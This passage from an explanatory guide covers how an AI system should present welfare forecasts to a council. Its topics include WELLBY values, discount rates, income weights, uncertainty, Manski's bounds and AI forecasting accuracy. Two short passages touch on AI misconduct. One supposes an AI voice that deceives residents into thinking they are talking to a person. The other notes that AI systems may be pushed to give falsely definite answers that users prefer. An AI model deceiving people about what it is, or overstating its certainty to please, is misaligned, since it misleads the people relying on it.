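The price year is easy to get wrong. HM Treasury tells officials to update the £13,000 for inflation and for growth in real income per person. If prices had risen by 30% since 2019 and real incomes had not changed, a WELLBY would now be worth £16,900 and the benefit would be £10.1 million. The table uses the 2019 figure, so it treats the £3 million as being in 2019 prices too. No newer base value seems to have replaced the £13,000. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the government planned to update the guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 version and did not announce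 another, according to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

### Benefits in later years

Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits that come later. The Green Book's standard rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, after removing inflation, so £1,000 of benefit in five years' time counts as £842 today. The rate has three parts:

0.5% for impatience + 2% for growing incomes + 1% for the risk of catastrophe = 3.5%.

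The 2% is included because people will probably be richer in future, and an extra pound does less for a richer person. A year of good health is not worth less to a richer person, so HM Treasury leaves out the 2% for effects on life and health and discounts them at 1.5%. Its wellbeing guidance also uses 1.5% for WELLBYs.

If half of the befriending service's effect lasted into a second year, the city would gain another 300 WELLBYs, worth £3.9 million before discounting and £3.84 million after discounting at 1.5%. The choice of discount rate matters little over so short a time but a lot over 30 years, when £1 million of benefit shrinks to about £640,000 at 1.5% and £356,000 at 3.5%. An AI system that applied the standard 3.5% rate to a childhood mental health programme would value its most distant benefits at little more than half of what they would be worth at 1.5%.

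The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom reviewed these rates for the Treasury in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) and recommended a single rate of 3% for nearly all projects, including health. Under their proposal, officials would instead let the money value of health rise over time as people grow richer. If it rose by about 2% a year, the results would be much the same as they are now. The calculations here use the rates in the February 2026 Green Book. An intervention report should give the rate it used and the benefits in each year before discounting. Freeman and Groom recommend showing these undiscounted benefits for projects that affect future generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately, but they would take up only a line or two in any report.

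### Who gains and who loses

A total can hide losses to some people. Under the AI system's second invented proposal, to replace care workers' visits with telephone calls, 2,000 residents would lose 0.20 points each, or 400 WELLBYs in total. If the city adopted both proposals as one package, the report could truthfully describe it as a gain of 200 WELLBYs without mentioning the 2,000 people who had lost a weekly visitor.

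When gains and losses are in money, there is also the problem that £1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. The Green Book deals with this through a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ group median income)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size. For a group on half the national median, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so £1,000 counts as about £2,460. For a group on twice the median, £1,000 counts as about £406. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer, taken from a review of international evidence. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, which would lower the first group's weight to about 2.4. An error in the group's income can change the weight more. If its median were 60% of the national one rather than 50%, the weight would be 1.94.

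HM Treasury requires officials to show weighted figures next to unweighted ones. Suppose a fare subsidy saves £1 million for bus passengers on half the median income and costs households on the median income £1.5 million. The subsidy loses £0.5 million unweighted but gains £0.96 million weighted. A reviewer needs both figures to see that the passengers are poor and that the subsidy is worthwhile only under a particular judgement about inequality. Freeman and Groom found that officials use the weights inconsistently, and recommended using them routinely.

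It is less clear whether WELLBYs should have an income weight, but weighting them seems to be a mistake, because the weight is meant to turn pounds into something closer to welfare and a WELLBY is already supposed to measure welfare. If the residents in the befriending example live on half the median income, weighting would raise the benefit from £7.8 million to £19.2 million. HM Treasury recommends the same WELLBY value for everyone regardless of income, for fairness. In its illustrative youth programme, it multiplies the £10,456 of income a young person gains from finding a job by 2.4, but leaves the £5,980 for improved wellbeing unweighted. The benefits of extra employment come to £7.5 million a year with the weights and £4.6 million without them.

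The Green Book's formula applies the weight to a change in income, although Freeman and Groom describe it as going on a poorer person's "wellbeing", which could suggest that WELLBYs should be weighted too. A more serious argument for weighting WELLBYs is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. Even if this view is right, income is the wrong basis for the weight, since a wealthy person who rates their life at 3 would get a lower weight than someone on a small income who rates theirs at 8. A report could serve both prioritarians and their opponents by leaving the WELLBYs unweighted and giving the residents' current life satisfaction.

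It should also show how the gain is spread, because the total is 600 WELLBYs whether everyone gains 0.30 points or one resident in ten gains 3. A money value based on what people would pay can treat the two cases very differently. For changes above about 0.5 points, HM Treasury suggests an optional check with a formula for how much income a person would give up for the gain:

income × (1 − e^(−gain ÷ 1.96)).

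For 200 people who each have an income of £30,673, a gain of 3 points is worth about £24,000 per person, or £4.8 million in all. The same number of WELLBYs spread evenly over 2,000 people is worth £8.7 million. The formula gives a lower figure for the 200 people because nobody can give up more than their whole income. That is hardly a reason to think that lifting them out of misery does less good.

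### The case for a single total

An AI system that ranks ten options has to put them in some order, and adding everything up is the obvious way to do it. The argument that a reviewer needs only the total runs roughly as follows:

1. A reviewer should choose the option that does the most good.
2. The good an option does consists entirely of its effects on people's welfare.
3. Welfare comes in measurable amounts that are comparable between people.
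4. Every important effect has a value in one common unit.
5. One person's gain can make up for another person's loss.
6. The total includes everyone the option affects.

If all this is true, the option with the largest total is the best one. The argument is attractive because comparing totals applies the same rules to every proposal and makes it harder for one vivid benefit to outweigh many dull ones. Few people would object to choosing the option that does the most good, provided that "good" is defined broadly enough, but the other premises are more doubtful.

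The usual objection to the idea that only welfare matters is that people also have rights. Suppose the city could replace its human callers with an AI voice for a tenth of the cost, and that residents would benefit just as much as long as they believed they were talking to a person. The net value would rise from £4.8 million to £7.5 million, but the city would be deceiving 2,000 people. Most people would think the deception wrong even if nobody ever found out, so subtracting the distress of those who do find out doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is to treat rights as conditions that an option has to meet before anyone compares totals. HM Treasury already treats objectives this way, since an option that fails to meet them cannot be good value however high its score. This works well for a flat prohibition, such as one on deceiving residents, but less well for interests such as the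 privacy of recorded calls, which people are often willing to trade for other benefits.

Philosophers also disagree about what welfare is. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), divided the main theories into those based on pleasant experience, those based on getting what one wants, and those based on a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Life satisfaction does not fit neatly into any of these. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people in lasting hardship often adjust their hopes to it. A resident who has been alone for ten years might therefore rate life at 7 with or without the calls, and a WELLBY total would show no benefit even to a reviewer who thinks friendship is good in itself. The usual reply is that the theories mostly agree in practice, since services that reduce loneliness tend to do well on all of them. That is probably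 right for befriending, and it is easy to check because the Office for National Statistics also asks people how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and how worthwhile they find the things they do. The reviewer should know if the forecast shows some of these measures improving and others worsening.

Some goods may have no common measure. Joseph Raz offered a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a councillor thinks that neither the befriending service nor the restoration of a medieval chapel is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly cheaper restoration would be the better choice. If the councillor still cannot choose, they were not equal, and a total that ranks one £10,000 above the other is falsely precise.

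Defenders of totals answer that the council has to choose anyway, and that any choice implies a price. HM Treasury similarly observes that an appraisal putting no value on a small reduction in the risk of death in effect treats safety as worth nothing. This argument is persuasive for road safety, where governments make thousands of similar decisions and could save more lives for the same money by making them consistently. It is less persuasive for the chapel, because a vote for it shows only that the council chose it, not that there was a correct price for the council to discover.

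Some effects might also have a value in principle that nobody can estimate. HM Treasury tells officials to put such effects into numbers if they can, and otherwise to describe them in words. Its wellbeing guidance gives the example of a flood barrier that would cost £1.2 million more with paths for walking and cycling. Nobody has data on what the paths would do for wellbeing, but between 20,000 and 22,000 people could use them over 20 years. The extra cost is therefore £55 to £60 per user, and a councillor can judge whether 20 years of riverside walks are worth that much even if nobody has estimated their value. This method would not help with the extinction of a species, because no amount of other goods can replace a species. Freeman and Groom suggest treating such losses separately, for instance by pricing them at the cost of meeting a legal target for protecting wildlife.

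In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejected the premise that gains to some people make up for losses to others, objecting that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. If replacing care workers' visits saved the city £6 million, it would have a net value of £0.8 million after subtracting £5.2 million for the 400 lost WELLBYs. Taxpayers would each save a few pounds, while 2,000 older people would lose the care workers' company. Economists sometimes reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the winners usually don't. If the proposal includes no plan for compensation, the reviewer has to decide whether the loss is acceptable, and needs to see it as a separate figure.

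Finally, a total may leave out some of the people an intervention affects. The Green Book normally counts only UK residents, with exceptions such as overseas aid. If the befriending contractor used a call centre abroad, the total would not include the callers' working conditions. Some residents are also hard to count. People with advanced dementia, for example, may be unable to answer a question about life satisfaction, so studies tend to leave them out, and a forecast based on those studies is partly a guess about them. Whoever reports the total should therefore list the groups it leaves out and say in which direction each would probably move it.

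HM Treasury requires more than a total. Its Green Book uses net present social value and the benefit-cost ratio for a first ranking. Officials should then weigh these figures alongside the objectives, effects that cannot be priced, public finances, risk, and who gains or loses. Under the guidance, they may not reject a proposal because its ratio is below some threshold, and a proposal with a ratio below one can still be good value if it has large unpriced benefits.

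Another reason to distrust thresholds is that the ratio depends on whether a harm is counted as a cost or subtracted from the benefits. The befriending service has a ratio of 7.8 ÷ 3 = 2.6. Suppose it also did £1 million of harm by drawing volunteers away from a local charity. Counting the harm as a cost gives 7.8 ÷ 4 = 1.95, while subtracting it from the benefits gives 6.8 ÷ 3 = 2.27. With a threshold of 2, the service would fail under the first method and pass under the second, although its net value is £3.8 million under both.

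Critics could fairly say that the Treasury's rule makes it too easy to defend a favourite project, since anyone can claim that it has large unpriced benefits. HM Treasury asks for rigorous scrutiny of proposals with low ratios, but how rigorous the scrutiny is depends on who does it. A city could protect itself better by requiring the intervention report to list the unpriced effects before the AI system calculates any totals. Supporters of a proposal that scored badly would then find it harder to claim a new benefit afterwards.

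## Kinds of uncertainty and how to write each down

The AI system forecasts a gain of 0.30 points from the invented befriending service, with an 80% interval of 0.00 to 0.60. The forecast could be wrong if the studies behind it are small, come from places unlike this city, or measure something other than life satisfaction. An interval can account for only some of these doubts, so a reviewer who sees just the interval has to guess which ones it covers.

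*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, about the quantity itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. People usually express direct uncertainty as a range or a probability, and indirect uncertainty as caveats or a grade. In a criminal trial, the probability that the suspect is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while doubts about the forensic expert's competence are indirect.

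Confusing the strength of evidence with the size of a risk can mislead people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat in the same category as cigarettes because the evidence that each causes cancer is about equally strong. The category doesn't measure the size of either risk, and van der Bles and colleagues report that it has caused considerable confusion.

An intervention report needs a finer division, because different doubts call for different entries.

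| Kind of uncertainty | What to write |
|---|---|
| Chance variation | A range, if it is wide enough to matter |
| Limited knowledge | A central estimate and an 80% interval |
| Doubt about the model or its transfer to a new place | The result under each plausible model, and whether the same option still comes first |
| Poor evidence (indirect uncertainty) | The main weaknesses of the studies, separately from the range |
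| Disagreement about values | A separate result for each view |
| Outcomes without a probability | A description, an early warning sign and a way to stop |

Chance matters less than one might expect for a large service. Luck decides which caller each resident gets and whether the two take to each other. Suppose that individual gains typically fall about 1 point above or below the average. Over 2,000 residents the luck mostly cancels out, and the average typically moves by only

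1 ÷ √2,000 ≈ 0.022 points,

which gives an 80% interval of about 0.27 to 0.33. For a service with 20 residents the same sum gives 0.22 points, nearly as much as the expected gain.

The rest of the AI system's interval must come from limited knowledge, since nobody knows what the calls do on average. A pilot can reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from chance. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate limited knowledge with a coin that has landed under someone's hand. It still has a 50% chance of showing heads, but anyone can find out by looking.

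Doubts about transfer are harder to put into numbers. The economist Charles Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), complains that researchers who run experiments discuss other populations in a few sentences at the end of a paper and rarely measure how much the difference could matter. Sometimes they could. Suppose that an ideal trial tested the calls only on people who live alone, who make up 60% of the city's isolated residents, and found a gain of 0.40 points. If the other 40% would gain somewhere between nothing and 0.40, the average gain is between

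0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24 points

and 0.40 points, however large the trial was.

The model itself may also be wrong. *RankCert* (2026) describes a test for choosing among eight AI tutoring policies with equal budgets by trying them on simulated learners. The test uses only families of simulators that have passed checks on their predictions, and it selects a policy only if the same one comes out best across them. It covers simulated learners rather than real ones, but a city could, with little effort, check whether the same one of its ten options comes out best across different models.

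When evidence is weak, a report should widen the range as well as add a caveat. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, explains in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) that it sets ranges by judgement instead of copying the 95% interval from a trial, because that interval does not account for doubts about the trial's design. A report should say whether its interval already includes such doubts. Otherwise, reviewers may discount a weak study twice or not at all.

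Disagreements about values do not belong in the interval, since no study could settle them. GiveWell's *How uncertain is our cost-effectiveness analysis?* contrasts the question of how much weight to put on better health compared with higher income with the factual question of how many people die of malaria. The discount rate involves both values and facts. Low rates favour fast, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions and high rates favour slower ones. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad let the rate vary over the full range found in the literature, as Manski describes in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026). A reviewer should see the answer at each end of the range, because someone who thinks future generations count equally has no reason to accept the midpoint.

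Finally, nobody can give a sensible probability to some outcomes. *The role of estimation in Mendelian randomization* recounts that a long line of thinkers, including the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, warned against taking economic estimates too literally for this reason. For example, fraud with cloned voices might become so common that older people stop answering the telephone. An AI system could give this a 3% probability, but the figure would have almost no basis. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest a "none of the above" category for possibilities that nobody has thought of. A city can prepare for some of these outcomes without a probability, for instance by checking every month how many residents answer their phones.

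### Central estimates, intervals and rare disasters

Suppose that the city is also thinking of turning an old school into a day centre. There is a 60% chance that the work costs £1 million, a 30% chance that it costs £1.5 million, and a 10% chance that the builders find asbestos and it costs £4 million. The most likely cost is £1 million, but the expected cost is

0.6 × £1m + 0.3 × £1.5m + 0.1 × £4m = £1.45 million.

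HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value, though it allows officials to use an expected value instead. An AI system that followed the definition would report £1 million, and a city that budgeted for many such projects this way would run out of money. The report should give the expected value and label it as such. In a symmetrical forecast, like the one for the befriending service, the most likely value and the expected value are the same.

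Expected values can also go wrong when an AI system multiplies them. Say that there are two equally likely cases. In one, 80% of residents take the calls and those who do gain 0.6 points. In the other, 40% take them and gain 0.2. Average take-up is 60% and the average gain is 0.4, which multiply to 0.24 points. But the expected gain is

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.28 points,

because take-up is high in the same case in which the calls work well.

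An interval means little without its probability. If the befriending forecast follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), its 50% interval is 0.14 to 0.46, its 80% interval is 0.00 to 0.60 and its 95% interval is −0.16 to 0.76. An author who wanted the service to look safe could choose the narrowest. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes a model summary table that gives one option a net value of "£55 million (± £5 million)" without stating the probability that the true value lies in that range.

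A P90 is a value that the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten. To find the P90 cost of a road, HM Treasury suggests ranking comparable roads by cost and taking the cost at the 90th percentile. This is a good way to budget for ordinary overruns. But in the day centre example, the P90 is £1.5 million, and a council that saw only that figure would not know about the asbestos.

Intervals hide rare disasters in the same way. Suppose that the befriending forecast ignored a 2% chance that the contractor leaks residents' details, criminals exploit them on a large scale, and average life satisfaction falls by 3 points. Including this would lower the expected gain to

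0.98 × 0.30 + 0.02 × (−3) ≈ 0.23 points,

which wipes out £1.7 million of benefit at £13,000 per WELLBY. The 80% interval would hardly change, moving from 0.00–0.60 to about −0.03–0.60. A report therefore has to list any such disaster on its own line, with its probability and its loss.

### How far the forecast can fall

A reviewer may care less about how wide a range is than about whether any value in it would change the decision. Sensitivity analysis tests this by changing one assumption and recalculating. In an example from HM Treasury, an option with a net value of £582,000 is still worth £432,000 if its equipment costs 40% more than expected. Scenarios change several assumptions together to describe a plausible future, such as one in which the contractor can't recruit enough callers, wages rise and residents lose interest. They are better at revealing problems that arise from several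 causes combined, but an analyst can easily write three scenarios and leave out the worst.

The switching value reverses the calculation and asks how bad an assumption would have to be for the proposal to stop being worthwhile. HM Treasury's option needs an initial investment of £2 million and would break even at £2.582 million. For the befriending service, the effect at which benefits equal cost is

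£3,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × £13,000) ≈ 0.115 points.

So the calls could do 60% less good than forecast and still be worth the money. This is easy to explain to a councillor, who might have no opinion on whether 0.30 is right but a fairly strong one on whether telephone calls do any good.

With a distribution, the report can also give the chance of exceeding the break-even effect. About 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the AI system's interval implies a standard deviation of 0.30 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.234 points. The break-even effect is (0.30 − 0.115) ÷ 0.234 ≈ 0.79 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is about 78%. At £10,000 per WELLBY the chance is 74%, and at £16,000 it is 81%. These figures take the AI system's forecast at face value and assume that it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

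Breaking even is a weak test when there are ten options. The hypothetical exercise class to prevent falls costs the same £3 million and has benefits of £6.3 million. To match it, the calls would need an effect of £6.3 million ÷ £26 million ≈ 0.24 points. The chance of that is only about 60%, even if we treat the class's benefit as certain. A report that gave only the 78% chance of breaking even would make the recommendation look safer than it is.

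Some reviewers will want a plain yes or no. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority's work on food risks, explains that analysts can give an unqualified conclusion if the people in charge first define how much certainty they require. For example, a council could require at least a 70% chance of breaking even, ideally setting that threshold before it sees the forecast.

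When several assumptions are uncertain, analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each assumption from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which benefits exceed costs is the estimated chance that the proposal is worthwhile. If the cost of the befriending service also varied, with a standard deviation of £500,000, the estimated chance would still be about 78%. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the effect, so estimating the cost more carefully would not be worth the time.

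GiveWell published a simplified model of this kind for mosquito nets in Uganda. Its best guess was that the nets do 18 times as much good per dollar as giving cash, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 7 and 27 times. One of the inputs with the widest range was the nets' long-term effect on income, valued at between 37% and 102% of the value of the young children's lives they save. GiveWell has also used tornado charts, which show how much the result moves when each input changes. None of these methods can reveal a benefit or harm that the model leaves out, and running a simulation 10,000 times can give the false impression that it covers everything.

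### Manski's argument against incredible certitude

Manski has argued for decades that policy analysts claim far more precision than their evidence supports, which he calls "incredible certitude". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that data yield a forecast only when combined with assumptions. Stronger assumptions produce more precise forecasts but are harder to believe. Scientists reward striking findings and the public rewards simple recommendations, so analysts are tempted to assume more than they can defend. People who use a forecast see the precise number but seldom learn which assumptions it depends on, so they base decisions on unjustified precision.

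There is some good evidence that warnings about uncertainty get lost before they reach the reader. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about a British debate on minimum prices for alcohol. One academic complained that supporters cited the number of lives the policy would save without admitting that the number came from a very uncertain model. The people who presented the model knew of this danger. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a graver case, in which an official review found that the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons had dropped or weakened expressions of uncertainty from the original intelligence assessments.

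The part about incentives may also apply to AI systems. They have no careers to advance, but their developers want users to like the answers, and users may well prefer definite ones.

Manski thinks experts should measure their uncertainty as well as admit it. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski observed that experts freely acknowledged doubts about the pandemic but did little to measure them credibly. Manski makes a similar complaint about two American climate reports from 2025. One, by the National Academies, described the harm from warming without discussing the cost of cutting emissions. The other, which the Department of Energy commissioned from five sceptics, stressed the cost and played down the harm. Even someone who thinks the Academies are far closer to the truth about the climate can agree that neither report helps anyone decide how much to cut emissions.

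Manski instead suggests starting with the weakest assumptions and reporting bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Suppose a trial offers befriending calls to 100 lonely people and nothing to another 100. In the first group, 80 people answer the final survey and 48 of them (60%) are no longer lonely. In the second group, 90 answer and 45 (50%) are no longer lonely. The usual estimate is a gain of 10 percentage points, which assumes that the people who didn't answer were like those who did.

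Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 20 missing people in the first group might still be lonely, so the true share who are no longer lonely is between 48% and 68%. In the second group it is between 45% and 55%. The effect could therefore be anywhere from −7 points (48 − 55) to +23 points (68 − 45). A bigger trial with the same share of missing answers would not narrow these bounds.

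| Assumption about people who didn't answer | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −7 to +23 |
| No more likely to have stopped being lonely than people who answered | −2 to +15 |
| The same, but at least half as likely | +4 to +12.5 |
| Just as likely | +10 |

The table is the best argument for Manski's method because it lets a reviewer see that the data alone do not show whether the calls help, and that adding a fairly mild assumption is enough to show that they do. A reviewer can form a view on whether lonely people are less likely to return a survey without statistical training.

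Combining several sources of data can also narrow bounds. In an example from Manski, three doctors' records give ranges of 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1 for the chance that a patient survives. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. An AI system could combine evidence from several cities in this way, but only by assuming that the cities are alike, which is often the most doubtful assumption.

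The method works less well for life satisfaction. Missing answers could be anything from 0 to 10, so with 20% missing in one group and 10% in the other, the bounds on the effect are 3 points wide, ten times the gain the AI system forecasts. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar approach in the 1950s, later played it down because it allowed for errors too large for the results to be useful. Manski replies that if the bounds are wide, researchers should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like.

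This is fair as a rule of honesty, but a council still has to vote. It knows, even without data to prove it, that 2,000 missing people would not all rate their lives at 10, and ignoring that would also be a mistake. Manski accepts that analysts should go on to add credible assumptions, and concedes that "credible" is subjective and may defy definition. The method can't remove judgement from a forecast, but it can show where the judgement comes in. Three or four rows like those in the table seem more useful for this than the widest bounds alone.

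Manski also proposes a way to choose when there are bounds but no probabilities. Suppose the effect of the befriending service could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.60 points. At the lower bound, funding it would lose £8.2 million, made up of £5.2 million of welfare and £3 million of cost. At the upper bound, rejecting it would forgo £12.6 million. A council that looked only at the worst outcome would reject it. Manski prefers to minimise the maximum regret, which is the largest gap between what the council gets and the best it could have got. If the council can offer the service to any number of residents at the same cost per person, it would follow this rule by serving about 1,200 of the 2,000, which limits the regret to about £5 million at either bound.

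Serving only some of the residents also helps by leaving others for comparison. But the answer depends heavily on the extremes. If someone raised the upper bound to 0.90 points, the number would rise to about 1,400, even if everyone agreed that 0.90 was very unlikely. When a forecast has reasonably well-founded probabilities, it is better to use them.

### Whether the mean is enough

Someone who wants to do the most good on average could object that most of this is unnecessary, because the expected gain already weights each outcome by its probability. On this view, two proposals with the same expected gain are equally good, and reporting a range adds nothing useful.

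GiveWell has had to take this objection seriously because it directs large sums to charities based on such estimates. For a long time, it published single best guesses without ranges. Grilo (2022) started a discussion of this practice in *Why does GiveWell not provide lower and upper estimates for the cost-effectiveness...*. In that discussion, Sam Nolan, who had spent hours adding ranges to one of the estimates, doubted that they would change any real decision. Noah Haber, a winner of a GiveWell contest for critics, disagreed, arguing that noisy estimates are more likely to look good by luck and that GiveWell should therefore rank charities by a cautious figure such as the 20th percentile.

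GiveWell decided to publish more ranges but to keep ranking by its best guess. It already reduces effect estimates when it doubts the evidence. One trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell cuts this by 87%, to 1.3%, partly because no other study has replicated it. Ranking by the 20th percentile as well would count the same doubt twice. Haber's rule would also reject the befriending service, which has an expected net benefit of £4.8 million, because its 20th percentile is about 0.10 points, or £2.7 million of benefit at a cost of £3 million.

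GiveWell seems right about this, provided that its cuts are about the right size, which it admits it cannot check. But reviewers may still need more than the mean, partly because some of them are averse to risk. Donors may accept a lower expected benefit in return for more certainty, as Shay Ben Moshe pointed out in Grilo's discussion, and HM Treasury tells officials to consider how much risk decision-makers are willing to take. The befriending forecast implies a 10% chance that the calls leave residents less satisfied on average, and a council might reasonably want to know that. This won't persuade someone committed to maximising expected benefit, because a city that funds hundreds of unrelated projects can expect its good and bad luck to roughly cancel out, and will usually do less good overall if it rejects the riskier ones.

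The value of further research is a better reply because it accepts the maximiser's own goal. Suppose that the city could find out the true effect before deciding. In about 78% of cases it would fund the service anyway and the knowledge would change nothing. In the other 21.5% it would avoid an average loss of £3.47 million. The knowledge is therefore worth

0.215 × £3.47 million ≈ £0.75 million.

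Economists call this the expected value of perfect information. It is the most the city should pay for a study, and a real pilot would be worth less, since it gives an imperfect answer and may delay the benefits. If the interval had been 0.25 to 0.35, with the same mean of 0.30, research would be worth almost nothing, so a maximiser can't decide whether to run a pilot from the mean alone.

Reviewers may also know things that the AI system doesn't. A councillor who has seen several befriending schemes achieve little should be more willing to believe a forecast of 0.30 if its interval is narrow than if it runs from 0.00 to 0.60. Joel McGuire argued similarly in Grilo's discussion that, given ten charities with the same estimated cost-effectiveness, a donor more sceptical than the analysts should favour those with less uncertain estimates. The reviewer must avoid counting the same doubt twice,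 which is another reason for the report to record any cuts the AI system has already made.

Ranges can mislead in such comparisons if they cover different kinds of uncertainty. Tanae Rao gives an example in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*. One charity relies on precise trials from another city, and another on less precise trials from the setting where it works. If analysts put ranges only on the trial results, the first charity looks safer. It may not be, because the results from the other city may not carry over. Rao concluded that every input should have a distribution, but no longer endorses all of the post's arguments. A city with limited time could at least make sure that the ranges for its ten options cover the same kinds of uncertainty.

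The mean is least adequate when a choice is hard to reverse. Suppose the befriending contract let the city leave after three months, having paid a quarter of the cost, and the true effect was clear by then. The city would avoid three-quarters of the losses in the bad cases, which would add about £0.56 million to the expected net benefit of £4.8 million. If the city instead had to close a day centre to pay for the calls, and the staff found other jobs, it could not easily go back. A maximiser can account for this by working out the expected value of each later choice in a decision tree, or by using real options analysis, which puts a value on flexibility. HM Treasury recommends both for decisions that are expensive to undo, but warns that real options analysis can create spurious accuracy because someone has to estimate the probabilities. Both methods need the probabilities of good and bad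 outcomes, which an AI system omits if it reports only 0.30.

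## How accurate AI forecasts of intervention effects are

The 78% chance that the invented befriending service breaks even depends on the interval that the AI system gave for its own forecast. Nobody can check that interval until the service has run for a year, but a reviewer can ask how the system did on earlier forecasts whose results are now known.

Researchers usually score such forecasts in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average, so researchers can use it to compare an error about exam marks with one about wages. If residents' life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the forecast gain of 0.30 points is 0.15 standard deviations. If a trial later reported a gain of 0.20 points, or 0.10 standard deviations, the absolute error would be 0.05 and the squared error would be 0.05² = 0.0025. Squaring gives large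 errors more weight. For example, errors of zero and 0.10 have the same average as two errors of 0.05, but twice the mean squared error.

These scores mean little without a benchmark, because most interventions have small effects and a forecast of zero is rarely far off. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example from web design, where companies test two versions of a page on their visitors. The changed page wins most of the tests in published collections, so a model that always picks it is right about 75% to 85% of the time but doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

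Coverage is the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. It cannot be calculated for forecasts that only call a benefit "likely". Coverage needs to be reported with the width of the intervals, since a range of −10 to 10 points would contain every possible effect on life satisfaction.

The calibration slope, which is ideally 1, shows whether forecasts are too extreme. If a system forecasts effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and trials find 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the slope is 0.5, because the measured effect rises by only 0.05 for each 0.10 rise in the forecast. This system ranks the three interventions perfectly, so it would be a good guide to which of ten options is best. But its forecasts are twice the measured effects, so it would be a bad guide to whether the best option is worth £3 million.

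### Vivalt's test on new economics trials

Economists often register a trial before running it, describing what they will do and measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used these registrations to test six AI models' forecasts for studies whose results came out in 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

Vivalt started with 100 candidate records from two public registries and kept 39 papers, nearly all randomised trials. Claude Opus 5 read the registrations, without the papers, and wrote questions about the effects. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the questions. One question was how many percentage points a group of pricing treatments would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. There were 14,103 questions at this stage, but most had no matching number in the eventual paper. Others matched a result that Vivalt could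 not convert into standard deviations, or one that answered a slightly different question. After these checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

The main danger in such a test is leakage, where a model "forecasts" a result that was in its training data. Vivalt excluded any paper whose findings might have appeared earlier, even in a seminar abstract or a media report. The models had no access to the web and had to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the final set but flagged some from excluded papers, so the flags seem to work at least some of the time. Vivalt also removed the papers each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample, and the models still beat the benchmark on the rest.

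GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error was 0.098, compared with 0.082 and 0.122 for a benchmark that always forecast the average effect in the other papers. Its squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the benchmark and 0.040 for always forecasting zero. Four other recent models did almost as well on the same questions, with squared errors of 0.023 or 0.024, while the older GPT-5.1 had a squared error of 0.030.

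Vivalt also tested how well an ordinary meta-analysis would predict results, using an older collection of development studies. Predicting each study from the others on the same intervention and outcome gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. This is much larger than the AI forecasts' error, but the effects in the older collection were also larger, which left more room for error. After Vivalt rescaled the effects, the meta-analysis had a squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance.

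The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3%. Wider intervals generally went with larger errors, so a wide interval was a sign that an effect was hard to forecast. On the papers since May, the calibration slopes were 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If the fitted line passes through zero, a slope of 0.86 means that a forecast gain of 0.30 points would on average turn out to be about 0.26.

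Asking a model the same question several times, as Ascher suggests, would have revealed little of this uncertainty. When Vivalt repeated the requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by an average of only 0.011 standard deviations, about a ninth of its mean error.

An error of 0.098 standard deviations sounds small, but with a standard deviation of 2 points it comes to about 0.20 points of life satisfaction. If the befriending forecast were too high by that much, the true gain would be about 0.10 points, just below the 0.115 at which the service breaks even. The interval of 0.00 to 0.60 seems about the right width by this standard. It implies a typical error of 0.234 points, and GPT-6 Astra's typical error, after Vivalt subtracted the chance variation in the trials themselves, was

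√0.0145 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.24 points.

### How far those results carry

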